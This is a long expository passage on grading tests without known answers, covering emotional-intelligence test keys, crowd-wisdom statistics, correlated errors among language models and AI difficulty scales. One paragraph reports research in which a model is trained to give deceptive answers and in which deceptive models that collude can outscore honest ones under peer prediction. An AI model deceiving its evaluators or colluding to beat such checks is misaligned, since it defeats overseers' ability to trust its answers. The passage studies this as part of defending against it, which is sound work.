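By 2025 Mayer and colleagues had accepted much of the criticism. In their paper on the revised test, the MSCEIT 2, they recall the objection that a general consensus might fail to identify people who are particularly good at understanding emotions. They also explain why they rejected two other replacements for consensus scoring. One was to ask the person in the photograph or story what he felt, but this works only for some questions, and some people react in unusual ways. The other was to take the answers from a single theory of emotion, but no theory is universally accepted, and even a good one fits the evidence imperfectly, so some answers would be wrong.

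They chose what they call veridical scoring. The publisher's team reviewed research on each branch and wrote new questions based on it. Eight psychologists with published work in the field, four women and four men, were from North America, Europe, Asia and Australia. They then received a manual of 12 to 22 pages for each branch. The psychologists gave every option of 159 questions full, partial or no credit. They discussed the questions they disagreed on, partly at a meeting of four of them in Toronto, and discarded questions with no clear answer.

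The earlier experts answered alone, and their votes set the answer key even when they disagreed. The new experts could read the evidence, hear each other's reasons and notice that a question had a second meaning, which is an improvement. The drawback is that their eight opinions were no longer independent once they had discussed a question.

The new questions on managing emotions also remove the ambiguity in the example of the employee who suppresses his anger, because they state the emotional outcome to aim for and ask which response would achieve it.

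### What the five studies found

The panel's work was the second of five studies. In the first, 43 adults tried out the questions while researchers watched, and their comments led to clearer instructions.

The third was a pilot with 523 people in the United States. Of the 153 questions left, 137 had some positive relation to a general factor, a common source of variation across the test. The team then removed most of those with a weak relation and kept 111.

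In the fourth study, the researchers gave these to a norming sample of 3,000 people, 2,700 in the United States and 300 in Canada. They had predicted that a single factor would describe the answers well, but it didn't. A model with four related factors, matching the four branches, fitted better. They cut the test to 83 questions, dropping some because they were too easy and seven because men and women, or people from different ethnic groups, responded to them differently. Internal consistency, which would be 1 if all the questions ranked people identically, was .88 for the whole test but only .56 for the branch on connecting emotions, the successor of the using branch. People's own estimates of their emotional intelligence had almost no relation to their scores (r = −.07).

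In the fifth study, 221 people took the old and new tests about two weeks apart. After correction for unreliability and the sample's narrow range of scores, total scores on the two tests correlated at .69. The correlation was .93 for understanding emotions and .29 for the connecting branch, which had been heavily revised.

These studies show that the new questions form a fairly coherent test, but they provide little evidence about whether the new key is more accurate than a vote. The questions, response formats and key all changed together, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between the old and new scores came from the key. Rescoring the 3,000 people's answers by proportion scoring would isolate the key's effect. It would also show which questions the panel and the public answered differently, which are the ones where a research-based key is worth the effort.

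The revised test is still less precise at high scores. A score of 130 has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points either way, compared with about 9 points for a score of 85. Mayer and colleagues tried to make the precision more even, and suggest that the pattern may be typical of tests about people. Their method of choosing questions may have contributed, because they removed questions on which the experts disagreed and questions that were only loosely related to the rest of the test. Either rule can remove a question that only very able people get right.

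### How much judgement is left

An answer key based on research still depends on people to decide which studies count, what those studies imply for an invented scenario, and how much credit a partly correct answer deserves. The same is true of answer keys in medicine and history. But unlike with a vote, someone who disagrees with the key can cite a study, and the panel has to respond to it.

In the pilot study, the questions based on short videos turned out to be too easy, so the team removed the partial credit the panel had given to some answers. They did this to spread out people's scores, not because of any new finding about emotion. That is a legitimate aim for a test maker, but to that extent the credit was based on the sample's statistics rather than on research.

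The answers may also go out of date. In 2001 the authors observed that psychologists' discoveries are contentious and have often been reversed, and the answer about Billy's self-esteem could be reversed too. A publisher that claims its answer key is factually correct therefore has to revise it when the evidence changes, even if this lowers the scores of people who gave the old answer. Discarding every question on which the eight experts disagree does not remove the mistakes they all share.

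Under the definition used so far, the MSCEIT 2 has a veridical key only for questions whose correct answer a study has established. Studies can plausibly do this for questions about how an emotion tends to change after an event. It is less clear that they can for photographs, where research may establish only how most people read the expression.

### The Eyes test

Each question in the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test shows the area around a person's eyes and gives four words to choose from, such as "playful" or "irritated". Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues published the standard adult version in 2001. They used photographs from magazines, so they had no record of what the people in them were feeling, and some may have been posing.

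Two of the researchers chose a target word and three alternatives for each picture, and at least five of eight judges had to prefer the target. The researchers then tested 40 pictures on 225 adults and students. They kept a picture only if at least half of this sample chose the target and no more than a quarter chose any one alternative, which ruled out four pictures.

This procedure makes the most common answer correct on each of the remaining 36 questions. Adults in the general population average about 26. Someone who always gave the sample's most common answer would score 36 and appear to be extraordinarily good at reading minds. If there was a picture in which most people misread the eyes and a few read them correctly, the procedure would have removed it or counted the mistaken answer as correct.

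### Language models that outscore people

A program trained on human writing and pictures is well placed to give the answer most people favour. James Strachan and colleagues reported in 2024 that OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than people on the Eyes test when the faces were upright, and worse when they were upside down. Its mistakes on the upright faces followed a similar pattern to people's. This suggests that it had learned how people label such eyes, though the labels may also be mostly true.

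In 2023, Xuena Wang and colleagues built a test for language models with an answer key explicitly based on consensus. A test-taker reads a short scene and divides ten points among four emotions according to how strongly the character would feel each. The key is the average answer of more than 500 adults, and answers closer to that average score higher. GPT-4 scored 117 on an IQ-like scale, above 89% of the human participants.

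A program can outrank people on such a test by matching their average answer. Suppose four people rate a character's anger at 2, 4, 6 and 8 points. The average is 5, so a program that answers 5 beats all four, although none of them gave that answer. Individual quirks cancel out in an average, so a program only needs to avoid such quirks to score well. Whether its answer is also more accurate than theirs depends on whether people tend to err in the same direction.

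In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave a broader set of five tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Test-takers read about a situation and choose what someone feels or what would help. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people in the studies that originally validated the tests. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests, which were about as difficult as the originals across five studies with 467 participants.

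The makers of these tests based their answer keys mostly on theories of emotion and specialists' judgement. For one of the five, the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, Mayer and colleagues note that the key follows one theory of how people's appraisal of an event produces a feeling. If the keys only recorded popular opinion, the average person should have scored higher than 56%, so the models' 81% reflects more than agreement with the crowd. The models chose the answers specialists consider right more often than untrained people did, an ability that would be useful in a program that gives advice. But the models may have read the theory, and some of the people marked wrong may have had defensible views that differ from it.

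None of these results shows that a model understands emotions better than the specialists who wrote the answer key, because a model that correctly recognised a feeling they had all misread would lose a point.

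## Recovering the right answers from people's responses

A consensus key makes the most common answer correct by definition. Statisticians and psychologists have also developed methods that treat people's answers as evidence about an unknown key. These methods can give more weight to people who seem to know more, and some can choose an answer that only a minority gave. But they depend on assumptions about how people make mistakes, which tend to fail on the questions where a better key would matter most.

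### When a majority is good evidence

The oldest result is Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Voters choose between two answers, one of which is right, and each voter independently has the same probability p of choosing it. If p is above one half, every increase in the size of the crowd makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance of error shrinks towards zero. With p = 0.6, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time. For 101 voters the figure is

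$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98$$

The theorem also implies that when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each voter is right with probability 0.4, the majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time.

For the most common answer to a question to be right, p has to be high enough on that question, not just on average across questions. On the ten-question test, the average person gets most questions right, but adding a million voters would not make the most common answer right on the three traps.

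The voters' errors also have to be independent. If 100 voters copy the same colleague, the majority is right only as often as that colleague.

*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) tested simple votes using more than 500,000 answers from nearly 2,000 people to 1,000 questions in 50 subjects. The crowd's answer was the most common one, or the median when the answer was a number. On average, it ranked at about the 65th percentile of individual answers to the same question, so a vote usually beats the typical voter, though a fair number of individuals still do better. Over a whole subject of 20 questions, the crowd reached about the 85th percentile, because individuals were inconsistent and even the best sometimes did badly. The crowd did worse when people saw the running consensus before answering than when they answered alone.

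### Working out who knows, without the answers

A simple vote counts everyone equally. If a tester knew each person's accuracy p_i, and errors were independent, the best rule for a question with two equally plausible options would be to give each vote the weight

$$w_i = \log \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}$$

Someone who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first person outvotes seven people like the second, but not eight. A person who is right half the time gets zero weight. One who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, so his vote counts for the other answer.

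The difficulty is to find the accuracies without an answer key. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) solved this in *Culture as Consensus*, for anthropologists who want to learn what a community believes and can't mark the answers themselves. Their approach, now called cultural consensus theory, assumes that person i knows an answer with probability D_i, her competence, and otherwise guesses. On true-or-false questions, two people then give the same answer with probability m_ij, where

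$$2m_{ij} - 1 = D_i D_j$$

Three people give three such equations, which is enough to find all three competences. Say that Ann and Ben agree on 74% of questions, Ann and Cal on 58%, and Ben and Cal on 56%. The three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, so Ann's competence is

$$D_{\text{Ann}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.16}{0.12}} = 0.8$$

Ben's is 0.6 and Cal's is 0.2. Including lucky guesses, Ann is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cal 60%. If Ann answers "true" to a new question and the other two answer "false", her weight of 2.20 is more than their combined 1.79. The method therefore picks "true" against the majority, though the probability that "true" is correct is only 60%.

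With more people, the equations won't all hold exactly, so researchers look for the competences that fit best. According to Romney and his co-authors, as few as four informants can be enough on a familiar subject. A poor fit can also reveal that a community contains two camps with different beliefs, because people then agree within each camp but not across them, and no single set of competences reproduces that pattern. Batchelder and Romney (1988) worked out the statistics for yes-or-no questions in *Test theory without an answer key*, treating them all as equally hard.

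Dawid and Skene (1979) had already faced a similar problem in medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, they used ratings by five anaesthetists of how fit 45 patients were for a general anaesthetic, on a scale from 1 to 4. Nobody had the true ratings. Their method goes round a loop:

1. Give each patient a provisional rating, for example the most common one.
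2. Compare each anaesthetist's ratings with the provisional ones, and record how often he says 1, 2, 3 or 4 when the provisional rating is 1, and so on for the other ratings.
3. Use these error tables to recalculate how probable each true rating is for each patient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

An error table contains more information than a single accuracy figure. If the table shows that an anaesthetist always rates patients one step too cautiously, his ratings are nearly as useful as correct ones, even though most of them are wrong.

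Both methods need an assumption that the data can't confirm. Ann, Ben and Cal would agree with each other just as often if they were right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. Cultural consensus theory rules this out by assuming that no one has negative competence. Dawid and Skene's loop avoids it when it starts from the most common ratings, which in effect assumes that the group is better than chance.

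Shared errors are a bigger problem. Suppose Ben and Cal are each right 60% of the time but always give the same answer, because they learned from the same bad book, while Ann is right 90% of the time. Ann agrees with each of them on 58% of questions, and Ben and Cal agree with each other on every question. The same equations treat Ben and Cal's agreement as evidence of knowledge, so they give both a competence of 1, meaning they are never wrong, and put Ann's accuracy at 58%.

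### An IQ test without its answer key

Bachrach, Minka and colleagues (2012), in *How To Grade a Test Without Knowing the Answers*, applied the same idea to a standard intelligence test and added the difficulty of each question. In their model, person p with ability a_p knows the answer to question q with probability

$$P(\text{knows}) = \Phi\left(\sqrt{\tau_q}\,(a_p - d_q)\right)$$

where d_q is the question's difficulty, τ_q is how sharply it separates people, and Φ is the share of a normal curve below a given point. A person who knows the answer gives it. A person who doesn't know chooses evenly at random among all the options, including the right one. With τ = 1, someone one unit abler than a question is difficult knows the answer 84% of the time. On a question with eight options, lucky guesses raise her chance of being marked right to about 86%.

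In item response theory, the tester knows the right answers and estimates people's ability and the questions' difficulty. This method estimates the right answers too. The program starts with every option equally likely to be correct and with broad estimates of ability and difficulty. It then repeatedly uses each estimate to revise the others. People who often choose answers that seem correct get higher ability estimates, and their choices then count for more in estimating the right answers to other questions.

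The data came from 120 people who had taken Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a test of 60 matrix problems, when the publisher standardised it for Britain in 2006. The program inferred the right answer to 46 of the problems from the responses alone. The best person in the sample got 50 right. People's scores under the inferred key were close to their scores under the real one, with a correlation of about 0.85.

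But someone who solved all 60 questions would score only 46 under the inferred key.

Bachrach and colleagues also drew 10,000 smaller crowds of each size from the sample. Their full model inferred more right answers than versions that left out either ability or difficulty. Leaving out ability, which is equivalent to taking a majority vote, reduced accuracy more than leaving out difficulty. The paper shows these gains only in a graph, but it gives figures for a second dataset, in which paid workers judged whether search results were relevant. The model got 210 of 369 judgements right, compared with 206 for a majority vote. Both results are modest for questions with only two possible answers.

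When the team gave the program the correct answers to some questions, crowds of 20 did better on the rest, and the more answers it had, the better they did. The program could judge people's ability directly by whether they got those questions right, instead of relying only on who agreed with whom.

In *Crowd IQ*, Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues (2012) gave 36 of the same test's harder questions to online workers for a few cents each, with five workers per question, and report that even a small crowd can outscore 99% of the population. Workers could preview a question and skip it if it seemed too hard, which probably raised the score. A crowd can also outscore 99% of people and still fail the questions that almost everyone fails.

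### Mistakes that attract people

The weak point of the Bachrach model is its assumption that people who don't know an answer guess at random. If a share k of a large crowd knows the answer to a question with R options, the right answer gets k + (1 − k)/R of the choices and every wrong answer gets (1 − k)/R. The right answer therefore always comes first, unless nobody knows it. Under this assumption, a large enough crowd leaves little need for anything more complex than counting votes, and weighting people by ability mostly reduces the number of people needed.

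On a trap question from the ten-question test, 60% of people choose the same wrong answer and 20% choose the right one. Under the model's assumptions, this could happen only if the popular answer were correct and about 47% of people knew it.

The ability estimates can sometimes correct this. In the model, a person's choice has the weight

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{R\,c}{1 - c}\right)$$

where c is the person's chance of knowing that answer. With four options, a person with a 90% chance counts for about as much as three and a half people with a 30% chance. The 20% who avoided the trap would win if their average weight were more than three times that of the 60% who fell into it. This is Stanovich and West's use of ability to choose between rival answers, carried out automatically.

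This condition is hard to meet. On the students' version of the card problem, each solver would have to count almost six times as much as each person who gave the popular wrong answer, and the solvers' modestly higher SAT scores probably don't justify that much weight. On the pyramid question, stronger students favoured the official answer, which was wrong, so weighting by ability would have increased the method's confidence in it.

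Dawid and Skene's error tables allow for mistakes that aren't random, but each table describes one person's habits across all the cases. Mistakes caused by a single misleading question don't show up as a habit.

### Answers more common than people predict

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to overturn a mistaken majority on a single question without any record of people's ability. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one more common than people predicted.

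The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. People who know about Harrisburg say no, but they also expect many others to say yes. The actual yes vote is therefore smaller than predicted. RetailWire reports that about a third of a group of MIT students answered no, although the group had predicted 23%, which made the correct answer "surprisingly popular".

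The argument for the rule compares two possible worlds, one in which Philadelphia is the capital and one in which it isn't. In the paper's illustration, 90% of people would say yes in the first world and 60% in the second. People know these percentages but not which world they live in, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, below nearly every prediction.

More generally, let v be the share of people who give the correct answer in the actual world, and w the share who would give that answer if it were false. Evidence for an answer is more common where the answer is true, so v is larger than w. A person who gives the actual world a probability of q predicts

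$$q\,v + (1 - q)\,w$$

Each person's prediction of the correct answer's vote share is less than the actual share, v, unless she is certain. The average prediction is then also less than v, so the correct answer gets more votes than people expected.

Prelec and colleagues show that asking people how confident they are is not enough, using two invented cases that match in everything except the predictions. The second case asks whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

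| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

(The averages in the fourth row follow from the probabilities in the paper's model.) No formula that uses only votes and confidence could get both questions right, because those numbers are the same for each.

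The team tested the rule on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items where people also stated their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

The improvement varied by subject. Errors fell by 48% on state capitals, but every question named the state's largest city, so people had many chances to mistake the largest city for the capital, as with Philadelphia. Errors fell by only 14% on general knowledge, even though the researchers had picked those questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them. On 81% of the general knowledge questions, people predicted a fairly even split, so their predictions seldom changed the result.

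The artworks show why a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter. For a piece worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, while a majority vote did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, so each leaned towards a low price. A majority vote counts this shared knowledge again for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule discounts what everyone expected, and in effect called a work expensive once about a quarter of the professionals voted that way.

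### What the rule cannot supply

The argument works only if v is larger than w, so somebody's answer must depend on what is true. If nobody has evidence, people vote the same way in both worlds and no answer is more popular than expected. If the evidence is misleading, the rule picks the answer that best fits that evidence. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents' information and competence limit the result.

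This is mildly encouraging for the card problem. A student who sees that the 7 matters can also see why most people will turn the 3, much as people who know about Harrisburg expect others to say Philadelphia. With several options, though, every unusual answer is likely to be more common than people predict, because few people think to predict it. The paper extends the method to questions with several options, but the extension also assumes that people reason well about how others will answer.

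The rule helps even less when only one person in a very large group has the right answer. In principle, a single vote makes an option surprisingly popular if nobody expected anyone to choose it, but a vote cast by mistake has the same effect. The rule can recover a right answer that a majority vote would miss, but not one that no respondent gives, because that answer's share of the votes is zero and can't exceed the predicted share.

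### Votes among language models

Researchers now also take votes among language models, sometimes to create an answer key without paying people. Different models largely make the same mistakes, so Condorcet's theorem supports this method less than it would if their mistakes differed.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, a pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

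Some of this agreement may be on correct answers that the key marks wrong, since both leaderboards use versions of the MMLU exam, which has some errors in its key. This would explain some of the rise in "shared errors" among better models. It can hardly explain the agreement among weak models, which also miss many questions whose keyed answers are correct.

The measure also doesn't reflect how often two models fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the number of shared wrong answers by the number of cases in which at least one model is wrong. If at least one model is wrong in 100 cases, both are wrong in 40 of them, and they give the same wrong answer in 24, then the first measure is 24/40, or 60%, and the second is 24/100, or 24%. The second is closer to the risk that a vote will fail.

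Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested majority voting with 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but a tester needs an answer key to identify the best model.

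At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the paper concludes that the models collectively contain the answers but that no vote can recover them. The figure doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because fifteen programs guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. The official answer key is also open to question, since only one specialist reviewed it in most areas of law.

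Discussion doesn't reliably help either. People did better on Wason's card task after talking in groups. But *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) studied groups of small language models that exchange views, and found that some groups came to agree confidently on false claims. The largest of these models was far smaller than today's leading systems, which may behave differently.

Testers also use a single model as a judge and count an answer as correct if it matches the judge's. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Like miskeyed items, the judge's mistakes lower a better model's score and raise the score of a weaker model that makes the same mistakes.

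A panel of models has the same weakness if its members share errors. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses the majority answer of eleven models to approximate the truth and reports each model's agreement with that majority as its "skill". When the task was to sort short texts into 14 categories, the best models agreed with the majority more than 99% of the time. The majority is probably right nearly always on such a routine task, but on a harder one the same number would show only how closely a model matches the consensus.

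*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) adapts the surprisingly popular rule to models. It uses the models' past answers to estimate how their answers correlate, instead of asking them to predict each other's answers. The paper reports that its methods consistently beat a majority vote without using any known correct answers, but the methods still choose among the answers that the models gave.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

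Peer prediction drops the search for a key and scores people directly. Economists designed it to encourage honest answers when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. One model, the source, answers a question. A second model, the expert, estimates how likely a third model's answer is, before and after it has read the source's. The source earns

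$$\log \frac{P(\text{third model's answer} \mid \text{source's answer})}{P(\text{third model's answer})}$$

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40%, the source's score rises by log 4, or about 1.39. If the estimate falls from 10% to 5%, the score drops by about 0.69. Each model serves as the source in turn, and the program adds up the results.

In principle, an exceptional mind fares better under this method than under a consensus key. Qiu and colleagues point out that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, and an answer that explains the trap would help predict their mistakes. A bare "five" on the pyramid question would not help anyone predict that most students would say seven. The models in the study mostly wrote several hundred words of reasoning, which gives the expert more information, although a weak expert may not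 be able to use it.

The team gave three versions of the Llama model 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, and the larger versions generally scored higher. Scores also tended to be higher in subjects where the models were more accurate. This correlation was 0.50 overall, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to accompany lower accuracy.

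The score correlated only weakly with whether a single answer was correct. The best correlation was 0.19, and with the largest expert it was −0.16. The paper attributes the low values to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong mark. This can't be the whole explanation, because a normally distributed score that separated right from wrong perfectly would reach about 0.8 if half the answers were right. A tester could use the method to compare models in mathematics, but not to decide whether a given answer is correct.

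The results against deception are stronger. The team trained a model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert model had about one sixtieth as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

The mathematical guarantee behind this is that no participant gains by lying if the others answer honestly and all share the same background expectations. Honest participants can still be wrong together, and the guarantee doesn't cover participants who cooperate in a lie. In one test with four participants, the honest ones scored higher when only one of the four was deceptive, but the deceptive ones scored higher when two or three were. A smaller expert did better in the same situation, but its results were also mixed when three of the four were lying.

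## Difficulty scales and mathematical tests that do not depend on human answers

A vote, even a weighted one, can only produce an answer that somebody has given. Another approach is to measure the difficulty of the tasks. A tester who knew how hard each problem was could report the hardest ones a mind can solve, just as a high jumper's result is the height he clears rather than his rank among the competitors. But nobody can yet measure a problem's difficulty as directly as the height of a bar.

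### Thorndike's scale

In the 1920s Thorndike and colleagues tried to make a difficulty scale by building 17 sets of tasks, labelled A to Q in order of difficulty. Each set had forty short tasks: ten sentences to complete, ten arithmetic problems, ten vocabulary questions, and ten directions or passages to understand. They called the level a person could reach the "altitude" of his intellect, and distinguished it from his speed and from the number of tasks he could do at a given level.

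They measured difficulty by the share of people who succeeded. Suppose 16% of ninth-graders get at least five of ten tasks right. If ability in the ninth grade follows a normal curve, the difficulty of those ten tasks is about one standard deviation above the grade's average ability. The team tested many groups, from adults with severe intellectual disabilities to college graduates, and combined the measurements into one scale.

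They also wanted an absolute zero, because without one you can't say that one task is twice as hard as another. Twenty degrees Celsius, for example, isn't twice as hot as ten, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water. They looked for the zero by experimenting with tasks that need very little intellect and by seeking a consensus of judges. Human opinion therefore helped to set the bottom of the scale, and its unit came from the spread of ability within groups of people. They could not have placed a task on this scale if nobody in any group could do it.

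### High-range IQ tests

Hobbyists have tried to extend the IQ scale upward with much harder questions. Kevin Langdon's 30-question Short Form test is well documented because he published his calculations in the journal of the Mega Society (1996), a club for people with extremely high scores. He had printed the test in the newsletters of high-IQ societies, and 175 people sent in answers, along with 217 scores from earlier tests. Langdon used 62 of those scores, all from three other high-range tests, to convert scores on his own 0-to-100 scale into IQs.

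The 62 earlier scores averaged 3.17 standard deviations above the general population, with an average deviation of 0.58. The matching scores on the new test averaged 66.2, with an average deviation of 17.4. Lining up the two sets gives a straight line, where s is the new score:

$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 16\left(3.17 + 0.58 \times \frac{s - 66.2}{17.4}\right)$$

A perfect score of 100 comes out at an IQ of 169, the highest in Langdon's table, which corresponds to roughly one person in 120,000. A score of zero comes out at 115 (his table has 116, presumably because he weighted the earlier scores), so the ten people who scored zero received IQs well above average.

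The scale therefore depends on the average of 62 reported scores. The volunteers chose whether to take part and which results to report. Nearly half of the scores came from Langdon's own earlier test, which had supplied 26 of the 30 questions. If people had reported results half a standard deviation too high, every IQ would be eight points too high. Among the 11 who reported a score on the Graduate Record Examination, an American exam for postgraduate applicants, the correlation with the new test was −0.62. People with higher scores on that exam tended to do worse on the new test, though chance may explain some of that in so small a group.

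Langdon's test may well have separated able people from one another, even though it could not show how rare their ability was. On one question, 101 people chose the same wrong answer and 44 chose the keyed answer. The 44 averaged 78 on the whole test and the 101 averaged 40, a gap far larger than the 11 points this question was worth. A consensus key would have marked the 101 correct.

### Rating what a task demands

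*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) bases difficulty on a description of the task instead of on how many people solved it. Its system, ADeLe, has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover features that make a question harder without demanding more thought, which are how unusual it is and how much work it involves. For example, getting ten easy additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it doesn't require a better grasp of arithmetic.

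A written guide for each scale describes levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three sample questions at each level. A language model, GPT-4o, applied the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. In the journal version, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026), five of the researchers also rated a sample of the questions. Agreement between their consensus ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

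*ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, defines an AI system's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. To keep other demands from interfering, the researchers judge performance at each level only on questions that demand no more than that level on every other scale. The result doesn't depend on which other systems took the test, which is an advantage over norm-based scores.

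The profiles also explain why a model can get seemingly contradictory results on two benchmarks that are both meant to test mathematical reasoning. One version of DeepSeek-R1 had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It correctly answered 90.5% of the questions in a benchmark that typically demands levels 0 to 2 on these scales, but only 13.3% in a benchmark of olympiad problems that demands about 4 or 5.

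Zhou and colleagues then trained a program to predict from the ratings which questions a system would get right. When given one question the system had solved and one it had failed, the program assigned the solved question a higher chance of success about 84% of the time, and 75% of the time on benchmarks it had not seen in training. Guessing would give 50%. The ratings therefore reflect some of what makes questions hard for these systems.

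It is less clear whether these scales can place a system far above people. The levels are supposed to be comparable across scales, and the rule of thumb is that about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve a question at level l, or one in 1,000 at level 4. But the paper suggests level 4 on the social scale for the Sally–Anne task, in which Anne moves a marble while Sally is out of the room and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Most children can do this by about the age of five.

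The top of the scale also depends on an assumption. When Zhou and colleagues fit a curve to a system's results, they add an artificial data point with zero success at level 20 and give it as much weight as all the real results combined. This stabilizes the curves, but the added point would largely determine the ability score of a system that answered everything correctly. They acknowledge that they have very few good questions at level 5 or above and that the scales will need extending.

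### Calibrating the levels to the world's population

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* tries to replace the rule of thumb with measurement. If a share p of the world's population can solve a question, its level is

$$L = -\log_B p$$

where the base B says how many times rarer success becomes with each step up. With B = 10, a question that one person in 100 can solve is at level 2, and one that a single person in a million can solve is at level 6. Level 0 means that everyone succeeds, so this zero is a fact about people and not an absence of demand. Doubling the level squares the rarity, from one in 1,000 at level 3 to one in a million at level 6. Whether that makes the task "twice as demanding" is a matter of convention.

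Language models estimate p. One prompt contained a problem about the length of a man's stride, which 19% of a large international sample of 15-year-olds had solved. The model had to adjust this figure for age, schooling, forgetting, health and other factors.

The researchers checked the method against known success rates by giving models a subgroup's rate and asking them to estimate the rate in the full sample. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning questions, the five models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points for the subgroup's unadjusted rate. On TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, the models were off by 12 to 16 points, compared with 12.9 for the unadjusted rate, so most of them made the estimates worse. They ranked TIMSS questions moderately well for countries such as the United States and England, but for a group that included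 Singapore, Finland and Egypt, their estimates had almost no relation to the real success rates.

An error of 0.03 in the estimated success rate can be serious when the true rate is low, because the formula uses a logarithm. Estimating 3.1% when the true rate is one in 1,000 lowers the level from 3 to 1.5, while estimating 53% when the true rate is 50% barely changes it. The method is therefore least precise for the rare successes that mark the top of the human range, and most of its data come from tests that ordinary schoolchildren and adults take.

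The bases also turned out to differ widely between scales.

| Scale | Estimated base B | How much rarer success becomes over four levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of work | 32 | about 1,000,000 times |
| Attention | 17 | about 87,000 times |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | about 2,000 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 670 times |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | about 9 times |
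| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | about 2.5 times |

Level 5 in attention and level 5 in quantitative reasoning are therefore far from equally rare. On the social scale, the slope was negative, so questions with higher ratings seemed easier for people, though the researchers attributed this to having too few examples. The calibration is most useful for showing that levels shouldn't be compared across the original scales.

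### When no human succeeds

"Measuring Above-Human Intelligence", an abstract from Keio University, presents this work. The formula can describe problems that are hard for nearly everyone. With B = 10, a problem that only one living person could solve would be at about level 9.9. If no one can solve a problem, p is zero and the level is infinite, whether the problem is slightly or far too hard for people. The same limit stops deviation IQ at about 195.

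The paper argues that measuring machines by people need not be circular, since we could take the average human foot as a unit of length and measure other things with it. The foot works as a unit because two feet placed end to end are twice as long as one. Nobody knows a corresponding way to add up the difficulty of problems. If success on one puzzle is independent of success on another, two puzzles that one person in 1,000 can each solve combine into a puzzle for one person in a million, but without that assumption they do not.

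A tester could measure difficulty without reference to human performance by counting something in the task, such as the number of steps in a chain of reasoning. This count has no upper limit. Zhou and colleagues considered generating questions this way but decided against it, because a scale of reasoning steps would have no common unit with a scale of knowledge or attention. The count also may not match how difficult a task is for a machine, which may do a thousand simple steps as easily as ten.

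### Tests that stop at human ability

Some recent tests avoid the question by including only tasks that people can solve. ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2025, consists of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule behind it, and applies that rule to a new grid. In a trial with about 400 people, each task in the evaluation sets was solved by at least two people within two attempts.

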